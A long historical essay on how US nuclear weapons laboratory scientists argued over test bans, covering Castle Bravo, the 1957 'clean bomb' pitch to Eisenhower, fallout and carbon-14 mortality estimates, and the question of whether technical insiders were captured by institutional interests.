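# How nuclear weapons scientists fought over test bans, and what it shows about the capture of technical insiders

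## What were the weapons laboratories, and what did a test ban threaten?

Between 1945 and 1992 the United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices to find out how they behaved. From 1954, foreign governments, campaigners and some scientists pressed it to stop. For most of the next four decades, the directors and many senior scientists of the laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons argued against a test ban, while other physicists who had helped build the same weapons argued for one. Most of the evidence was secret, so presidents and members of Congress could rarely check the technical claims and had to decide whom to believe.

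Critics of the laboratories said the directors opposed a test ban because the laboratories depended on testing, while defenders said the people who designed the weapons knew best what the weapons needed. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of the weapons and the institutions that made them.

### The weapons and their makers

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium and plutonium, and fusion, the joining of light ones, usually heavy forms of hydrogen. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses a fission explosion to start fusion. A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Fallout is the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion,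 some of it nearby within hours and some across the world over years.

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, opened in 1943 as the design site of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, and built the first nuclear devices in about two years. A second design laboratory, Livermore, opened in California in 1952. Sandia, in Albuquerque, began as the Los Alamos division for ordnance engineering. It became a separate corporation in 1949, managed by the telephone company AT&T, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Sandia's engineers make the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, such as the radar and the firing system. They could test most of these without a nuclear explosion, so a test ban affected Sandia far less than it affected Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear explosive.

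The University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore under contract to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that Congress had created in 1946 to own and direct the country's nuclear work. The designers were university employees who spent federal money on research that they mostly could not publish. Lewis Strauss, a financier, chaired the five-member Commission from 1953 to 1958 and opposed a test ban throughout. Congress oversaw the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose leading members tended to want more weapons work. The Department of Energy took over the laboratories in 1977.

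### The hydrogen bomb and the second laboratory

Weapons scientists were taking sides before the test ban debate. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, advised against it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The commissioners referred the question to President Truman. In their memorandum, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they described a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more and conceded that the Commission could not settle the matter. Truman decided in favour of the bomb on 31 January 1950.

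Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the Super, thought Los Alamos was not doing enough to build it and wanted a rival laboratory. When the Commission refused, Teller took the case to the Joint Committee and the Defense Department, and won allies in the Air Force. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, calls this familiar account of Livermore's origin partisan and incomplete. Hacker, who was Livermore's historian, gives more weight to Ernest Lawrence, the head of the university's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Lawrence had started to build a giant accelerator at a disused naval air station in Livermore to produce bomb materials. The accelerator failed, but it left the Commission with a site. Meanwhile, a team of young Berkeley physicists had carried out a difficult measurement at a 1951 test in the Pacific. By 1952 a second laboratory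 could draw on an existing site and team, and the Commission gave way.

Livermore opened that September under Herbert York, who was thirty and later became a prominent supporter of a test ban. It had 123 staff and a planned budget of $600,000. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, gave such low yields that onlookers called them "fizzles". Yet Hacker shows that the laboratory had well over a thousand staff and $14 million a year before its designs began to succeed. Failed tests did it little harm, but a shortage of tests might have harmed it more.

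The quarrel over the Super resumed in the spring of 1954, when the Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) traces the case to a group around Strauss that included Teller and the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover. The formal charges covered Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his earlier left-wing associations, and the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned him closely about the advice of 1949. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Robb read out a sentence Oppenheimer had signed, that a super bomb "should never be produced", and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered that it opposed the programme. The majority of the hearing board found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission revoked his clearance that June, but cited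 his character and associations as the grounds.

It is hard to measure how much the hearing frightened other scientists, but the Commission clearly had the means to punish them. Nobody could advise on weapons without a clearance, the Commission controlled clearances, and a man whose advice had angered its chairman had just lost his. But dissent did not always end an advisory career. Rabi chaired the General Advisory Committee until 1956. Hans Bethe, the physicist who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, had also opposed the hydrogen bomb, yet in 1958 he headed a presidential study that judged Soviet tests detectable, as Time's *For Survival's Sake* recalled.

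### Castle Bravo

A Los Alamos design made nuclear testing a public issue six weeks before the Oppenheimer hearing opened. On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the United States exploded a device that used a new kind of fuel. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The test, Castle Bravo, remains the largest the country has carried out.

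The device stood on a coral reef, so the explosion lifted a great mass of radioactive material and dropped it on the surrounding islands and sea. American officials blamed a shift in the wind, but the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) cites a 2013 government report that attributed the local contamination to the explosion itself. American forces evacuated 236 islanders, but did not move those on two of the atolls until two days after the explosion. The 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, but sailed home with radiation sickness. Later research put their dose at 290 roentgens, when the Commission allowed its own staff 3.9. One crew member died that September. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that 665 Marshall Islanders were overexposed and that traces of the fallout reached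 Australia, India, Japan, the United States and Europe.

The Commission ran the tests and was also the main official source on their dangers, so its statements, and any errors in them, mattered. On 31 March 1954, Strauss gave the press the parts of a report to the president that security allowed (Strauss 1954, *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*). When questioned afterwards, he said a hydrogen bomb could be made large enough to "take out a city", which alarmed the public further. When the Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to halt the tests, the Commission and the State Department drafted a reply saying the islanders had no medical reason to expect lasting harm, but some of the islands proved uninhabitable for years.

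Two days after Strauss's press conference, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, rejected the idea within the month. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published, they reasoned that the United States was ahead in weapons technology, and that Moscow could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. Any account of the laboratories' influence has to allow for such powerful allies, who wanted tests for reasons that had nothing to do with the laboratories.

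Fallout was the main reason people demanded a test ban, but there was more than one way to reduce it. In June 1957 Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to the White House to promise President Eisenhower "clean" bombs, which would produce little fallout. A partial test ban, covering tests in the air, under water and in space, would remove most of the fallout and leave underground testing legal. Only a comprehensive test ban, covering all nuclear explosions, would stop the design laboratories from testing. The difference mattered a great deal to the laboratories. Of the 1,032 American tests that the National Academies count, 815 took place underground, most of them after the partial ban of 1963. The National Security Archive judges that this ban made underground testing routine.

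### What a test was worth to a laboratory

A test showed whether a design worked. The National Academies describe nuclear explosions as the "definitive" feedback on a designer's work and suggest that many were really experiments, since they explored new concepts and some did not go as expected. Designers also used the results to correct the computer models they relied on to estimate how a weapon would behave in untested conditions.

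Tests also trained weapon designers. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, by three Livermore managers (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), called weapon design "largely an empirical science" that rests on judgement. Designers took years to acquire that judgement, and senior ones passed it on. The report warned that without tests it could decay in as little as three to five years, "as we found" in the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which the governments had declared without a binding treaty. The American pause, however, lasted less than three years, from 31 October 1958 to 15 September 1961, according to the Nevada National Security Site's *NTS 50th Anniversary Newsletter*. The laboratory may well have seen skills begin to slip in that time, but a decay over five years is an extrapolation.

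In July 1959 Teller, who had become Livermore's director in 1958, told the Commission that the moratorium was the most important factor in the laboratory's programme, according to the notes in *Livermore's Director Files*. The staff who worked directly on tests had fallen from 350 to about 150. The next February Teller wrote that some weapons involving "really new ideas" could not be developed at all without tests. But he also hoped for one or perhaps two further generations of weapons under a complete moratorium, with more elaborate calculations and a freer use of fissile material. In January 1961 the next director, Harold Brown, described progress without tests as real and important, though "considerably diminished". The directors' letters describe a laboratory that had slowed but was not collapsing, though the Commission funded Livermore, so they had reason both to lament the loss and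 to show that the laboratory was still worth its money.

Competition between the two design laboratories raised the stakes of a test ban. They met in more than 50 formal design contests during the Cold War. In the late 1980s, a Livermore scientist joked to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that the Soviets were the competition "but Los Alamos is the enemy", a line repeated in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023). Los Alamos staff had been gleeful when Livermore's first two tests failed. Livermore made its name with the small, powerful warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, which the Navy deployed in 1960. The MIT thesis *Warhead politics* says the forces that shaped both laboratories' strategies included military demand and congressional support for competition. A laboratory served military demand by producing new designs that succeeded in tests. The rivalry could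 also be useful. Los Alamos scientists showed that a Livermore scheme for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb was infeasible, a correction that few people outside the two laboratories had the knowledge to make.

### Capture, and why a test ban is a good place to look for it

Experts or officials are captured when their judgement bends towards the interests of the institution they work for, depend on or oversee. Economists popularised the term by studying regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate. Material capture works through pay, budgets, careers and access. A scientist might keep quiet about doubts for fear of losing a clearance. Cognitive capture works through shared assumptions. The person sincerely believes what suits the institution, so a test of honesty would not reveal the capture.

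Gusterson, who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, found that the scientists had practical reasons to stay and also believed in their work. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reported in 1996 that they valued strong funding and freedom from grant proposals and tenure fights. Secrecy also made it hard to leave, because they might not be able to show another employer what they had done. They considered their work honourable, and Gusterson interpreted nuclear tests as rituals of initiation into the community. An unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Gusterson had arrived as a former anti-nuclear activist and came away calling the work "important and honorable". This may have been a fair-minded change of view, or a small sign of how persuasive the laboratory was.

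A test ban threatened the central activity of these laboratories, which were also the leading experts on the policy. Before the United States stopped testing for good, the law asked the three laboratories to recommend whether the country needed any more tests. Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) recounts that in 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, received a request for all 15 tests the law allowed, with six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. By then, Livermore's future as a weapons laboratory was in doubt. Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards* reports that an official panel proposed moving Livermore's design work to Los Alamos in February 1995, and that President Clinton's decision that August to end all tests deepened the uncertainty.

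Designers who were right about the need for tests would have made the same recommendations, so an interest of this kind does not prove that anyone's judgement was biased. But the case offers evidence that disputes about capture often lack, because insiders with similar knowledge disagreed in public and technical predictions could be checked against later experience. The main proposals and decisions were as follows.

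| Date | Proposal or decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Nehru calls for a standstill on tests | The Joint Chiefs reject a moratorium |
| October 1958 | Eisenhower suspends tests as talks on a comprehensive ban open | The Soviet Union resumes testing in September 1961, and the United States follows |
| August 1963 | Washington, Moscow and London sign the partial test ban | Testing moves underground |
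| July 1974 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign a treaty to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons | Testing continues below the cap |
| 1977–1980 | President Carter negotiates for a comprehensive ban | The talks end without a treaty |
| August 1985 | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, begins a moratorium | The United States keeps testing |
| Autumn 1992 | Congress passes a moratorium, and President George H. W. Bush signs it | The September 1992 test remains the last American one |
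| August 1995 | Clinton declares that the United States will end all tests | The laboratories turn to maintaining weapons without tests |
| September 1996 | Clinton signs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | The treaty goes to the Senate |
| October 1999 | The Senate votes on the treaty | The Senate rejects it |

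## What did scientists tell Eisenhower about clean bombs, and were they right?

Strauss had been promoting cleaner bombs for a year before he took Teller and Lawrence to the White House in June 1957. In June 1956 a committee of doctors and other scientists published a report on radiation, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to Eisenhower "by way of reassurance", complaining of misleading headlines. In July, with the year's Pacific tests nearly over, Strauss announced that the Commission was learning to confine fallout to the target area. Time's *Measured Fall Out* quotes his claim that the tests had been important from "a humanitarian aspect", a phrase that the physicist Ralph Lapp soon mocked in print. In October, while the Democratic presidential candidate, Adlai Stevenson, was campaigning against hydrogen bomb tests, Strauss's *Memorandum for the President* (1956) forwarded a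 defence of testing that a group of scientists had endorsed, and the White House gave it to the Sunday papers.

By the following summer a halt to testing looked possible. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, was in London negotiating over a temporary suspension. On 14 June 1957 the Soviet delegate proposed a halt of two or three years, with control posts in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and the Pacific, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1957), a group founded by Manhattan Project veterans. On 19 June, five days before the scientists spoke to him, Eisenhower (1957) said in *The President's News Conference* that he would be delighted to arrange a temporary suspension on satisfactory terms.

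### The week of 20 June 1957

On 20 June Lawrence, Teller and Mark Mills, a theoretical physicist at Livermore, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about their progress with clean weapons. Its members needed little persuading. Senator Henry Jackson had come back from a visit to Livermore talking of bombs "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite". Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman, alerted Strauss to the testimony and to the scientists' planned visit to the president, according to the notes for chapter nineteen of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Eisenhower later said he had seen the scientists because the Joint Committee asked him to. The laboratory could therefore reach the president through Congress as well as through Strauss.

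The Federation of American Scientists reported that, in a 40-minute meeting on 24 June, the three scientists told Eisenhower they already knew how to make a hydrogen bomb with 95% less fallout and were confident that more work would remove nearly all the rest. They also described peaceful uses for nuclear explosions and argued that a government could hide its tests. The conversation touched on Linus Pauling, the chemist then collecting scientists' signatures against testing; the State Department index to the official record lists his name on its second page.

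Eisenhower did not dispute the physics, but replied that world opinion was turning against the tests and that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Towards the end he suggested that the country might share its clean bomb technology with "the other fellow". Teller did not object in the room, but once outside he asked Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary, to tell Eisenhower that sharing would be a bad idea.

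The scientists then told reporters they could make weapons that were 96% "pure". Two days later, on 26 June, Eisenhower told a news conference that the scientists wanted four or five more years of tests, and that they would then have "an absolutely clean bomb". He said it would produce "no fallout to injure any civilian or any innocent bystanders". He was now explaining why tests had to continue, a week after welcoming a pause in testing.

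The claim became stronger as people repeated it. The 95% figure was roughly what one test had achieved in 1956. The scientists' claim that nearly all the remaining fallout would be eliminated was a forecast, and the phrase "absolutely clean" made it sound like a guarantee. The scientists had encouraged this, and nobody at the meeting had both the knowledge and the inclination to correct it. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had also heard their appeal and remained sceptical. He wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban, but his doubts were about policy. The people who could have raised technical doubts, including Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, were not at the meeting.

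Eisenhower was also a sympathetic listener. In *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Hewlett and Holl recount how a Commission official briefed him in November 1952, a week after his election, on the first full-scale hydrogen explosion, which had destroyed an island. He approved of the research but saw no need "for us to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". Because he worried about this, a bomb that destroyed only its target must have appealed to him.

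### Fission fraction

When a heavy atom splits, it leaves lighter atoms, many of them radioactive. Two of these, strontium-90 and caesium-137, cause much of the long-term concern because each takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. The body also takes up strontium-90 like calcium and stores it in bone. Fusion leaves mostly helium and none of these fission products. But a hydrogen bomb still needs a fission trigger, and most designs add more fission because it is an efficient way to get extra energy. The fission fraction, the share of the total yield that comes from fission, roughly determines how much long-lived fallout a bomb of a given size can make.

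If fission supplies 50% of a 1-megaton bomb's yield, it releases 500 kilotons. Reducing that share to 5% lowers the fission yield to 50 kilotons and cuts the fission products tenfold. That is a real improvement, but the bomb, which its makers would call 95% clean, would still release more fission energy than three Hiroshima bombs.

Where a bomb's debris lands depends on the height of the explosion, not on the fission fraction. A bomb that explodes on the ground, as Castle Bravo did, drops much of its radioactivity nearby. The same bomb exploding high in the air produces far less local fallout, and its debris spreads thinly round the world. Strauss's statement of July 1956 mentioned "operational" factors that could localise fallout, and one such factor, the height of the explosion, could be changed without a new weapon.

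### The argument that testing was humane

Teller and his colleagues had a better case than their critics usually allowed. The United States was going to keep hydrogen bombs whether or not it stopped testing. If it ever used them, fallout from the existing weapons would kill people hundreds of miles from any military target, including people in neutral and allied countries. Designers knew how to reduce the fallout but had to test their changes. A ban would therefore keep the weapons dirty without reducing their number, so anyone who cared about the victims of a future war should want testing to continue. Cleaner devices would also make the tests themselves less harmful.

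This argument has some force. In March 1958 Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, reported on a war game in which bombs with a total yield of 7,000 megatons had exploded. He called the results incalculable and thought life on the planet might end. If half the yield came from fission, such a war would release 3,500 megatons of fission energy. If 5% did, it would release 350. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated that all atmospheric tests together released about 190 megatons of fission energy. A war with clean bombs would therefore still spread almost twice as much fission debris as all those tests, but the tenfold reduction could save a very large number of people far from the explosions.

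Who would benefit, though, depended on who used the clean bombs. An American clean bomb would not protect Americans from Soviet fallout, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed little interest in the idea. According to the *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957), aides reminded Eisenhower in July that Khrushchev had called it stupid to talk of clean weapons that did a dirty job. Eisenhower's suggestion to share the technology followed logically from the humane argument, but Teller opposed it. There was an obvious reason to object, since sharing a design would also reveal how to build better weapons. But not sharing meant that the humane benefits would come second to keeping the American lead.

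Samuel Cohen, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, offered a partial answer in a secret 1959 report on small fusion weapons. He argued that if only one side had clean weapons, the other could match their military effect only with larger, dirtier ones, which would hurt it politically. The political damage might restrain an enemy fighting a limited war over territory he hoped to keep, but it would probably matter little in an exchange of thousands of megatons.

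Clean bombs would also have killed people near the target, because blast and heat depend on total yield, whatever its source. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield. Eisenhower himself reminded Strauss of this rule, saying that a 40-megaton bomb would do only about half again as much damage as a 10-megaton one. By the same rule, a 1-megaton bomb with no fallout would do severe blast damage out to about four times the distance at Hiroshima, and over about sixteen times the area. Even if no civilian suffered from fallout, as promised, a clean bomb could kill everyone in a large city.

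### How clean the tests were

The tests of 1956 to 1962 covered almost the whole range from dirty to clean. The yields and fission fractions below are the commonly published figures. Multiplying them gives the last two columns, with the Hiroshima bomb taken as 15 kilotons.

| Test | Date | Yield | Fission fraction | Energy from fission | Equivalent in Hiroshima bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuni (United States) | May 1956 | 3.5 megatons | 15% | 525 kilotons | 35 |
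| Navajo (United States) | July 1956 | 4.5 megatons | 5% | 225 kilotons | 15 |
| Tewa (United States) | July 1956 | 5 megatons | 87% | 4,350 kilotons | 290 |
| "Tsar Bomba" (Soviet Union) | October 1961 | 50 megatons | about 3% | 1,500 kilotons | 100 |
| Sedan (United States) | July 1962 | 104 kilotons | about 30% | 31 kilotons | 2 |

The 95% claim was therefore true. Navajo, a Los Alamos device, had reached that figure eleven months before the White House meeting. But the Tewa test, held within two days of Strauss's statement about humanitarian progress, released almost six times as much fission energy as Zuni and Navajo together.

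Making a bomb cleaner made it heavier or reduced its yield. A 1954 Los Alamos study suggested that a clean version of one bomb would lose between two-thirds and three-quarters of its explosive energy. In 1961, Soviet designers halved the yield of a 100-megaton design to limit its fallout. York, then Livermore's director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb. He gave the estimate to the Commission's staff in October 1956 and wrote to them about it again on 11 July 1957, less than three weeks after the White House meeting. Bradbury had warned them in early June that making bombs cleaner inevitably reduced their yield. Strauss ignored the warning, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb.

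Both laboratory directors, Bradbury and York, had described the main drawback in writing, so the laboratories were not hiding it from their funder. It didn't reach Eisenhower because of who spoke to him and what Strauss chose to pass on. He would have learned more from ten minutes with the two directors than from forty with three enthusiasts.

The extra weight of clean bombs was a particular problem because the armed forces were moving from bombers to missiles. Zuni had weighed six tons and Navajo more than eight, much too heavy for the missiles then in development. In 1956 York had told the Commission that Livermore was close to a small, light hydrogen bomb that was expected to double the energy released per pound. It would get most of that energy from fission and produce far more fallout. This work led to the Polaris warhead. Livermore's most important project was a dirty bomb while its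 leading scientists were promising the president clean ones.

Teller seems to have wanted both clean weapons and a warhead that would increase fallout. In February 1958 he and Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who also advised Livermore, argued for clean weapons in a *Life* magazine article, "The Compelling Need for Nuclear Tests". That April Mills died in a helicopter crash at the Pacific test site. Teller feared that Eisenhower might cancel the coming Hardtack series before Livermore could test the Polaris warhead, so he asked Mills's widow to write to the president in support of the tests. She also gave a newspaper interview at his request, but refused to appear on a television show because she thought it "undignified". The clean bomb was the public reason for Hardtack, but in private Teller was at least as anxious about the Polaris warhead, which would increase fallout.

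The Hardtack test series included several clean designs, and the Commission planned to explode one at Bikini in front of foreign observers. That device weighed ten tons before its builders added shields of lead and treated paraffin to keep its neutrons out of the sea. The Commission called off the demonstration in the summer of 1958. By then Senator Clinton Anderson, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, had said on television that if the Commission really believed its chairman, Strauss, it would hold some clean bomb tests. Strauss all but called him a liar in reply, and Anderson told the Senate that Strauss was "the modern apostle of McCarthyism". Anderson's television remark was unfair to the test programme, which did include clean designs, but it was close to the truth about the stockpile.

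Published lists of American weapons include a reduced-fission version of at least one large bomb, the Mark 36, which aircraft carried in the late 1950s. But the services did not make clean weapons standard. They wanted the most yield for the least weight, and the laboratories supplied it. Bradbury complained in January 1958 that Los Alamos might become a factory for bombs "in whatever size or shape the customer wants". The closest later weapon to a clean bomb was the neutron bomb, a small warhead that used fusion to kill soldiers with radiation while limiting blast. The United States built some in the early 1980s but kept them at home after protests in Europe.

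Livermore came closest to keeping its promise in October 1962, when it exploded a device of roughly ten megatons over the Pacific. Later accounts put fusion's share of the yield above 99%. The test came a little over five years after Eisenhower's news conference, and the laboratories had gone almost three of those years without testing. Teller's forecast of what designers could do holds up well. The 1963 treaty then ended tests in the atmosphere, and nobody could test a device of that size at full power underground. This case is evidence for the view that a test ban stopped designers from making weapons cleaner.

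But most testing still lay ahead. The United States tested underground for another 29 years without producing a clean arsenal. Cleaner weapons were physically possible at many yields, but designers and their customers generally preferred lighter ones. The argument that a test ban would prevent clean bombs was true in a limited sense, but it had little bearing on the weapons the country would actually have built.

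### Peaceful explosions

The scientists' other hopeful claim was that nuclear explosives would be useful in engineering. If a hydrogen bomb could dig a harbour quickly and cheaply, a test ban would deprive the world of a valuable tool. This use did require clean devices, because an explosion that digs a crater throws debris into the air, and nobody would want to use a canal contaminated with fission products.

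Teller and Strauss had already discussed changing the amount of dust in the atmosphere and clearing Los Angeles's smog by blowing a hole in the surrounding mountains. The Commission's Plowshare programme, set up in 1957, was a little less extreme. Its first major proposal was a harbour on the north-west coast of Alaska, which the Commission shelved in 1962 after Inupiat villagers and some of the project's biologists objected. That July, the Sedan test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater some 100 metres deep. Most of its energy came from fusion, but the wind still carried its fallout across several states.

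The next idea was to break up rock underground and release natural gas. Three experiments between 1967 and 1973 produced gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no company sold it to the public. The US programme ended in 1977 after 27 tests, with no commercial use. The Soviet Union set off about 120 peaceful explosions between 1965 and 1988, and some of them worked. Soviet engineers put out burning gas wells that other methods had failed to extinguish, and used the shock waves to map deep rock. Peaceful explosions therefore had some practical uses, but in the United States they failed by the standard their advocates had set, which was large public works at low cost.

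Peaceful explosions had a second attraction for opponents of a test ban. An engineering explosive and a weapon are nearly the same device, so a treaty that permitted one would let a laboratory keep learning about the other. Eisenhower still took the idea seriously. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records his talk with John McCone, who had replaced Strauss as chairman of the Commission in 1958. Eisenhower was sympathetic to exempting contained explosions if the United Nations could observe them.

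### Carbon-14 and Sakharov's estimate

Even a bomb with no fission would leave some radioactivity, because fusion releases neutrons, which turn ordinary atoms into radioactive ones. Fusion releases more neutrons than fission does for the same energy. A Livermore designer told Herken that they would "activate everything in sight". Much of this radioactivity fades in hours or days. But when a neutron strikes nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, it can produce carbon-14, which takes 5,730 years to lose half its radioactivity. Plants absorb the carbon-14 as carbon dioxide, and it then enters the bodies of everyone who eats them.

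Designers considered trapping the neutrons inside the bomb with boron. But the boron could absorb them only after a hydrogen-rich material had slowed them down, and that material produced radioactive carbon in the explosion, so, as the designer put it, "you're back where you started from." The people who worked on the problem knew that "absolutely clean" was wrong on this point.

The best-known estimate of deaths from atmospheric testing came from Andrei Sakharov, who had led much of the work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the Soviet Union's most famous dissident. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, had encouraged him to write about the American clean bomb, and in 1958 Sakharov published a paper on carbon-14 in *Atomnaya Energiya*. He concluded that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. Carbon-14, which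 a clean bomb would also make, accounted for about 6,600 of those deaths, and long-lived fission products for most of the rest. Countries had already tested roughly 50 megatons, which he estimated would kill half a million people.

The deaths would occur over thousands of years, and no doctor could ever identify one of them. The method adds up the radiation dose that every person will receive while the carbon lasts, then multiplies the total by the risk of death per unit of dose. It assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. A modern round figure for the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological effect. At that rate, the calculation gives 50 deaths if a thousand people each receive one sievert, and also if a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, although each person's risk in the second case is only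 1 in 20,000.

Sakharov's figure for deaths per megaton from carbon-14 was more than twice what later estimates imply. That is close for a calculation that depends on how many people will be alive in the year 6000. In 1993 the United Nations' scientific committee calculated that carbon-14 from all atmospheric tests would eventually deliver about 26 million person-sieverts, assuming a future population of 10 billion. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that is 1.3 million deaths. The committee's estimates of the tests' total yield have ranged from about 440 to 545 megatons, which gives between 2,400 and 3,000 deaths per megaton.

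The biology is less settled. Sakharov counted inherited disorders and weakened resistance to infection as well as cancer. Researchers who followed the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have not found a clear increase in inherited disease, and his claim about infection never gained much support. The evidence for cancer is stronger. Studies of nuclear workers have found that cancer deaths rise with dose even when exposure is slow, though the doses studied were far higher than most people receive from fallout. In 2012 the United Nations committee advised against predicting numbers of deaths by multiplying very small doses by very large populations, because the uncertainties are too great. Most radiation authorities still assume harm at every dose when they set safety limits. Sakharov's total is best read as an estimate based on that cautious and plausible assumption, and the true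 figure could be much lower.

His position was also less independent than it may appear. The Soviet government was campaigning for a test ban in 1958 and had announced a halt to its own tests that March, so a paper attacking the American clean bomb was welcome. The paper could be correct and still serve his government's interests. Its calculation, like Teller's claims, has to be judged by its assumptions.

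### Teller against Pauling

In the United States the argument over fallout became a contest between Pauling and Teller. In May 1957 Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry, circulated an appeal to end testing. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a version signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries. On 20 February he and Teller debated on a San Francisco television station.

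Teller said that nobody had shown with good statistics that such small amounts of radiation did any damage, and that they might be harmful, harmless or even helpful. In print, he and Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout with that of being an ounce overweight. Pauling described the same danger in numbers of people, citing thousands of children with inherited defects and thousands of deaths from cancer. Teller and Pauling each accused the other of misleading the public.

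Teller and Pauling were often describing the same quantity. The United Nations figures imply that carbon-14 from all the tests will give an average dose per person, added up over all future generations, of about 2.6 thousandths of a sievert. That is roughly what a person receives from natural sources in one year. The added risk to an individual is negligible, as Teller insisted, but across billions of people it means a very large number of deaths if Pauling was right about small doses. Which description should guide policy is a moral question, because it depends on whether a government may impose a tiny risk on people who have not agreed to it and gain nothing from it. Comparing that risk with being overweight does not answer the question.

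Both men overstated what biologists knew. Pauling gave firm numbers when the evidence supported only a range, which included very little harm. Teller was too quick to treat a lack of proof as a lack of danger, since effects of the predicted size would have been undetectable among ordinary cancers. His weapons work made him an authority on fission fractions, which few outsiders could check, but he was as much an amateur as any other physicist on the effects of small doses. The public had little chance of noticing where his expertise ended.

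### How long the meeting's influence lasted

After seeing the scientists, Eisenhower became more willing to let tests continue, though he did not abandon the idea of a test ban. *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1957) records that he approved Hardtack on 9 August. Later that month his negotiators in London offered to suspend tests for up to two years, but only as part of a wider disarmament package that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The meeting may not have caused any of this, since the Defense Department and the Commission wanted Hardtack anyway. The meeting's clearest effect was to give the president a respectable public reason for doing what they wanted.

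In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Eisenhower began to consult a wider group of scientists. Rabi met him on the 29th, with Strauss present. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Rabi's view that accepting the advice of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake. Eisenhower answered that he had thought them eminent in their field, and everyone agreed that they were. When he asked whether the different groups of scientists respected one another, Rabi said only that they had known each other for twenty years or more.

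Rabi argued for stopping tests on military grounds, not because of fallout. His committee believed that the Soviet missile warhead had a defect that further tests would reveal, so the United States had an interest in both sides stopping soon. He said more tests would improve American weapons, but the Soviets would catch up. Strauss objected that the Soviets could always "steal our secrets", and Goodpaster asked whether they might test undetected. Eisenhower wanted the scientists to meet and resolve their differences, but science could not settle them, since Rabi and Teller disagreed mainly about which risks to accept. In the following months, Eisenhower continued to worry that Stassen believed one group of experts and Strauss another.

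By the spring of 1958 Eisenhower was less swayed by the promise of a clean bomb. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* contains a draft statement that Dulles had ready, in which Eisenhower would announce that, after the summer's tests, he did not intend to authorise any more for two years. Eisenhower dropped the plan, but on 9 April he told reporters that he was considering an immediate halt to testing, and an alarmed Strauss telephoned Dulles. Three days later a Buffalo newspaper reported that Teller's influence with the president was waning after his "error" on the clean bomb. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that on 10 July Eisenhower expected to have to make a political decision soon. He wanted the Commission to add any tests it really needed to the series then under way.

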